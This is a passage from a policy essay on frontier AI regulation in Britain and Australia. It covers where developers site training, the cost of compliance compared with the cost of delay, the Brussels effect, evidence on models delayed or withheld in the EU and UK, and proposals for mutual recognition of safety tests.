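A government that wants to host training has to worry about all four. Reynolds relies on leverage and withheld models, because Britain has little frontier training to lose. His colleague Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, called this an overstatement. Developers can lawfully train on material they own or have licensed, and those that copy without permission risk a civil claim but probably not prosecution.

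### How easily training can move

A developer that has not yet chosen a site can train almost anywhere with enough power, fast network links and permission to import chips. Moving is harder once it has built. It can copy its data and a half-trained model to another country, but it also needs tens of thousands of suitable chips there, and those are probably already in use. Conditions therefore influence where a developer builds its next site much more than where it completes a training run already under way.

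Site decisions since 2025 give little sign that safety laws drive developers away. OpenAI announced plans for data centres in South Korea with Samsung and SK in October 2025, ten months after the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. A month later, Anthropic said it would spend US$50 billion on American data centres, starting in Texas and New York. New York's legislature had already passed a frontier AI bill, which the governor signed that December. Anthropic also signed its Queensland lease two months after Albanese announced mandatory standards, though that campus is reportedly for inference.

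OpenAI's other choices abroad include Norway, which has cheap hydroelectric power, and the United Arab Emirates, which has energy and abundant capital. Energy and capital could explain most of these decisions without AI law playing a part. The evidence is also incomplete, because companies rarely disclose which places they rejected or how much of a site they will use for training.

### The obsolescing bargain

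In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about American multinational companies, the economist Raymond Vernon described how a government's bargaining position improves after an investor builds. He called this the "obsolescing bargain". A government that wants a copper mine starts in a weak position because it lacks the capital and skills, and nobody knows whether the mine will make money. It therefore offers low taxes and few conditions. Once the mine is profitable, the company can't move it, and the government's officials have learned how the business works. The old terms then look too generous, and the government demands higher taxes or a share of ownership.

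Investors know in advance that a government can still tax a site and change the law after construction, so they ask for assurances before they spend the money. Anthropic's request for certainty about copyright fits this pattern well. Albanese's view that Australia can set the terms only before companies build is compatible with it, because he was thinking of a different power. He meant the power to withhold approvals, which a government has already granted by the time the site is built.

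A training site differs from a mine because its most expensive parts wear out or go out of date quickly. Suppose a site costs US$50 billion, two-thirds of it for chips that lose their value evenly over five years, and the rest for buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. The developer's exposure to the host changes as follows:

| Time since opening | Value of chips | Value of buildings and power equipment | Total at stake |
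|---|---|---|---|
| On opening | US$33.3 billion | US$16.7 billion | US$50 billion |
| After two years | US$20 billion | US$15 billion | US$35 billion |
| After four years | US$6.7 billion | US$13.3 billion | US$20 billion |

The host's bargaining power is greatest when the site opens. By the fourth year, the developer is deciding whether to spend another US$33 billion on new chips, and it can install them in another country if the host has treated it badly. A government that wants the site to stay at the frontier therefore has to attract new investment every few years. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study of foreign manufacturers in developing countries supports this reasoning. It found that manufacturers, unlike mining companies, did not steadily lose bargaining power, partly because technology kept changing.

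Vernon's theory fits the land, the grid connection and the long contracts better. In Queensland, much of the risk from new conditions may fall on the builder, Zerra DC, because Anthropic is only a tenant. If a new condition drove Anthropic out, Zerra DC would be left with a very large building designed for one kind of customer.

Parliament could promise not to raise levies or change the power rules for a site's first five years, which is as long as the chips last, and to pay compensation if it did. A developer could then predict its main costs over the period in which it has to recover most of its money. The regulator would remain free to update the safety duties, but those changes usually cost developers much less.

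### What compliance and delay cost

Take the same US$50 billion site, and suppose the host's safety rules require a programme that costs US$20 million a year. That is 0.04% of the capital cost. Now suppose that the site is complete but officials take three months longer than planned to approve its opening. If the investors need a return of 10% a year on their money, the delay costs:

US$50 billion × 10% × 3/12 = US$1.25 billion

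Each day of delay costs about US$13.7 million, so a year of the safety programme costs as much as a day and a half of delay.

The US$20 million is only an assumption. A more realistic upper figure is the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models from several leading developers. That budget is about £66 million, or roughly US$88 million.

| Item | Cost | Share of capital cost | Delay that would cost the same |
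|---|---|---|---|
| Safety programme, one year | US$20 million | 0.04% | 1.5 days |
| Safety programme, 15 years, in present value | US$152 million | 0.3% | 11 days |
| Programme with the British institute's budget, one year | US$88 million | 0.18% | 6 days |
| Three-month delay | US$1.25 billion | 2.5% | 91 days |

The cost of a delay depends on when it happens. If the developer has spent only a tenth of the money, a three-month delay costs US$125 million in lost returns. If the chips have arrived, they also lose value while unused. At the rate in the earlier example, that loss is nearly US$1.7 billion, which brings the total, including lost returns, to about US$2.9 billion.

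The developer's size also matters. Three months of delay at a US$1 billion site would cost US$25 million, only slightly more than one year of the safety programme. A developer of that size might well choose its country by the cost of compliance, which is a good reason to exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties or let them do less testing.

For a frontier site, though, the comparison suggests that a government should worry more about how long its officials take than about how much safety work it requires. Fifty extra officials at A$200,000 each would cost A$10 million a year, which is less than the developer would save if they shortened a single approval by one day. A notice is also much cheaper for the developer than a permit with no deadline.

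### Conditions that cost more

This comparison doesn't work for conditions that a developer can't meet by spending more. If copyright law requires the owners' consent and the developer can't find most of them, it can't train lawfully in that country. A developer may therefore accept a country's safety duties and still avoid it because of its copyright law.

An open-ended power to halt training is also hard to price. Suppose a developer expects a 5% chance each year of a three-month halt that leaves the whole site idle and costs US$2.9 billion. The expected cost is about US$146 million a year, seven times the cost of the safety programme. A limit of 45 days would halve the expected cost. Without a limit, the developer can't calculate it, and a cautious lender will assume a long halt.

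The scope of a halt order matters as much as its duration. If the order stops one dangerous run but lets the developer use the chips for customers or other models, the developer avoids most of the loss. A government could therefore keep a strong power to halt dangerous training without deterring every investor. It would need to define the grounds for a halt, set a short deadline for review and allow other work at the site to continue.

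Infrastructure conditions can also cost far more than the safety programme. In the earlier example, renewable certificates for a 1-gigawatt site cost A$140 million a year. Developers may accept that because they have to buy power wherever they build, but a country with expensive electricity has less room to add conditions.

### The evidence from environmental rules

Economists have long studied the pollution haven hypothesis, the idea that strict environmental rules push factories into countries or regions with weaker ones. Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the American evidence in 1995 and found little sign that such rules had a large effect on competitiveness. One difficulty was that clean and dirty places differ in many other ways, such as wages and the age of their factories.

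Later researchers found clearer effects by comparing similar places under different rules. In 2002 Michael Greenstone compared American counties under stricter air pollution rules with other counties. Over 15 years, the counties with stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs moved elsewhere in the United States, so the national loss was smaller.

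Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the international research on environmental rules in 2017. They concluded that strict rules have small adverse effects on trade, employment and the location of plants, mostly in the short run and in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, nearby customers, skilled workers and existing investment mattered more.

AI training lacks some of the things that keep factories in place. A developer can send finished weights abroad for almost nothing, and a training site doesn't need to be near customers. Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier found in 2005 that American environmental costs had a larger effect on imports in industries that could move easily. The average result for factories therefore probably understates the effect of an expensive condition on training. Even so, this evidence gives little reason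 to expect a developer to give up a good site over a cost of 0.04%.

### The Brussels effect

Reynolds argued that a British law could do only so much because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He considers writing rules for an industry that is elsewhere just as bad as hosting the whole industry without rules, Constantin reports. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right that Parliament has this power. Britain already approves medicines developed abroad, and it has at least one frontier developer to regulate at home, Google DeepMind in London. It is harder to tell whether a developer would rather comply or leave.

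Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, explained how some governments manage to regulate foreign companies in an article called *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which she expanded into a book in 2020. The EU often changes products worldwide without asking any other country to adopt its laws. If a company has to meet a strict EU rule and finds it cheaper to make one product than two, it sells the EU version everywhere. Bradford lists five conditions for this:

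- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The government has the staff and powers to enforce its rules.
- It prefers strict rules.
- It regulates something that can't easily move, such as sales to its consumers.
- Companies can't cheaply separate their production for that market from the rest.

Bradford contrasts consumers, who mostly stay where they are, with capital, which can leave. Her theory therefore gives little support to strict rules based on where a developer trains, because the developer can avoid them by training elsewhere. It can't avoid rules on sales in Europe without giving up European customers.

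The last condition holds for some parts of AI development. Training a second frontier model for one market is expensive, so rules on training data, or on tests of the model itself, can affect the version everyone uses. Changing an output filter or switching off a feature in one country is much cheaper. European rules are therefore more likely to change how developers train a model than how it answers users in Brazil.

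The EU is weakest on Bradford's enforcement condition, since its model evaluation unit began with 36 staff. Developers have still taken its rules seriously. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral all signed the voluntary code of practice in 2025. Meta and xAI, which refused all or part of it, did not leave the European market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

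Australia and Britain can't expect the same influence, but they may not need it if a condition is cheap to meet. Suppose a developer has US$50 billion in annual sales, 4% of them in Britain, and complying with Britain's condition would cost US$20 million. If it left Britain to avoid that cost, it would lose US$2 billion in sales and leave those customers to its competitors. Leaving a country with only 1% of its sales would still lose it US$500 million, 25 times the cost of complying.

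The developer may still refuse, to avoid setting a precedent. If 30 countries each demanded a separate US$20 million programme, the total would be US$600 million a year, and the delays could cost far more. Companies sometimes do withdraw a service from a fairly large market. In August 2023, Meta blocked news on its Canadian platforms to avoid a law that would have made it pay publishers. But news was a small part of Meta's business. A developer that withheld its main model would give up all its business with the country's customers, or leave them with an older product.

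Small countries can also benefit from European rules. If a developer already writes a safety framework for the EU, Australia can ask for the same document with almost no extra work. Australia would have more trouble imposing a condition that no other government has, such as placing its own experts inside companies in San Francisco.

### Have developers withheld models?

Reynolds's main fear was that Britain would pass a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. Officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. The worry is reasonable because the institute depends on voluntary cooperation. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, but the institute would still want developers to share information that lawmakers had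 not thought to require.

The best evidence on delayed models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. As mentioned earlier, it found that 11% were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States.

The researchers found 68 cases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained on personal data. Models for images, sound or video had more trouble than text models. EU and British data protection laws are broadly similar, but the researchers think the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. This supports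 the idea that slow and unclear rules deter companies more than the duties themselves.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of their data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later (reported in Figueiredo, 2026). The lack of strong evidence of delays so far is encouraging for the EU, but it doesn't show how developers would respond to a large fine or a recall.

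Most of the delays also involved releases other than the best model available at the time. Britain never waited for the model ranked highest on a leading capabilities index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was ranked highest, although European developers could use the model through its API from the start. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any other company in the study. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed a public release in either market.

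Companies gave different legal reasons for the earlier delays. Taylor Wessing (2024) links OpenAI's to the AI Act, Meta's to data protection law, and Apple's to the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition on large platforms. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and that its chatbots arrived there 18 months after their American launch. Google's AI summaries of search results came nine months late and reached only eight EU countries at first.

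According to CEPA, an American think tank, the companies say they are being prudent, while many European policymakers believe they are slowing launches to make a political point. Both could be true, because a company with a real legal doubt has little reason to resolve it quickly if its customers will blame the regulator.

Surveys of smaller firms suggest that regulation causes wider delays. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of American ones. The survey came from The App Association, a trade group with an interest in lighter rules. According to the survey, six in ten start-ups and small technology firms in the EU and UK face delayed access to frontier models, and delayed models and launches cost European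 firms an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year. The six-in-ten figure is hard to reconcile with GovAI's much lower count of delayed releases, unless many firms met short delays or a few late models affected many firms. The association also combined the UK with the EU, so it is impossible to tell whether the AI Act was responsible.

The most serious loss of access in 2026 resulted from an American order, not from the rules of the countries that lost access. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Hürriyet Daily News,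 *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*).

Britain had no frontier AI law in June but still lost access. GovAI's researchers think American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. A country that avoids regulating developers in order to keep its access is therefore guarding against only one possible cause of losing it, and perhaps the smaller one.

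Developers' own statements also weaken the idea that any safety duty will make them leave. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked in September for outside evaluators and for permission under competition law to coordinate on safety. Much of this had already become law in Europe in August 2025. A company that already pays for outside testing may also welcome the duty for commercial reasons, because it gains if its rivals have to do the same.

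### Does regulation increase trust and growth?

The Commons committee argues that safeguards make people trust AI and therefore use it more. It cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity. After ten years, the economy would be larger by roughly £120 billion at the lower end and up to £400 billion at the upper end. Only the part of this gain that would not happen without safeguards counts as their benefit. If distrust would otherwise prevent a tenth of the gain, good safeguards would be worth £12 billion to £40 billion, before subtracting their cost.

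The government has accepted the basic idea. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Narayan told MPs that the country will benefit from AI only if "people adopt it with trust". In September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Less than three months later, Reynolds ruled out one of those interventions. His position is also hard to reconcile with the clause the government added to its cyber security bill in October, which could let the government inspect foreign AI companies.

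Survey evidence supports the first half of the committee's argument better than the second. A 2025 survey by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and only 46% were willing to trust it. Yet 66% used it regularly, so many people evidently use AI without trusting it. In Australia, half used AI regularly but only 36% were willing to trust it.

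Comparisons between countries don't help the committee much either. People in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich ones, although few emerging economies had strict AI laws. According to the App Association, nearly two-thirds of American start-ups actively use AI, but only half of those in the EU and UK do. These differences make it hard to argue that people need strict rules before they start using AI, but they don't prove that regulation reduces use, because income, language and the supply of local technology companies could explain them.

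Trust probably matters more where one decision affects many people. A student can stop using a chatbot after a bad answer, but a hospital that wants a model to read patients' records has to convince its doctors, its insurer and perhaps a court that the model is safe. An independent test gives the hospital evidence to show them. Residents who object to a data centre can also delay or stop a project, so a developer may gain more from local confidence in the host's rules than from increased chatbot use.

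Serious accidents also affect investment. The Australian government announced six duties about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach, so a developer that had planned a site in August had new rules to consider in November. Basic safeguards that prevent some accidents, and a law that already explains how the regulator will respond to the rest, should make such sudden changes less common. This part of the committee's case doesn't depend on how many people say they trust AI.

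### Joint standards and mutual recognition

If one country has too little leverage, several can act together. Under a joint standard, they write the same requirements into their laws. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts tests or approvals from the others, even if their laws differ in some details. Britain could then accept an evaluation by Japan's AI Safety Institute without repeating it.

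Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about 12% of the world's economic output. With the EU they produce about 30%, slightly more than the United States. A developer might ignore one of the smaller countries but could hardly ignore all of them. Members of such a group would also have less reason to weaken their rules to attract developers, because a developer that moved from Australia to Canada would face the same safety duties.

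Recognizing other countries' tests also saves time. If five countries each took three weeks to test a model, one after another, a developer would wait 15 weeks before it could sell in all five, but only three weeks if they all accepted a single test. Anthropic's Japanese branch has asked for roughly this arrangement.

Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed methods. Each government still decides whether to allow a chemical. The OECD estimates that the system saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year. A similar system would suit AI, because countries could share test evidence but decide for themselves whether to allow a release, since they may accept different levels of risk.

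However, AI tests are less settled than chemical tests, and AI models change much faster than chemicals. An international network of AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, has run joint tests, but no country has to accept another's results. A developer might also choose the least demanding tester in the group, just as critics expect private evaluators to compete by offering easier checks.

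Shared systems can fail, as one did in aviation. Regulators around the world relied heavily on the American approval of Boeing's 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, they learned that American officials had left too much of the work to Boeing. European regulators then did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An AI agreement would similarly need regular checks on each country's testers, and a right for any member to run extra tests when it had a specific reason for doubt.

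The American government might oppose an agreement that mostly affected American companies, and it could respond with trade measures or new limits on access. The June order showed how quickly the government can cut off a model. A group that included the United States would be much safer for its members, but American officials might demand weaker duties as a condition of joining. The other countries could start with incident reports and recognition of tests, which place little burden on developers, and leave powers to stop a model to national law.

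Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is a better argument for an international agreement than for having no law. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the Commons committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use it to secure a global convention on AI safety and security. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "new global code" for AI. Australia plans to legislate early in 2027, probably before other governments agree on anything. Its bill could still let the regulator accept foreign tests that meet Australian standards, so parliament would not need to pass a second law after an agreement.
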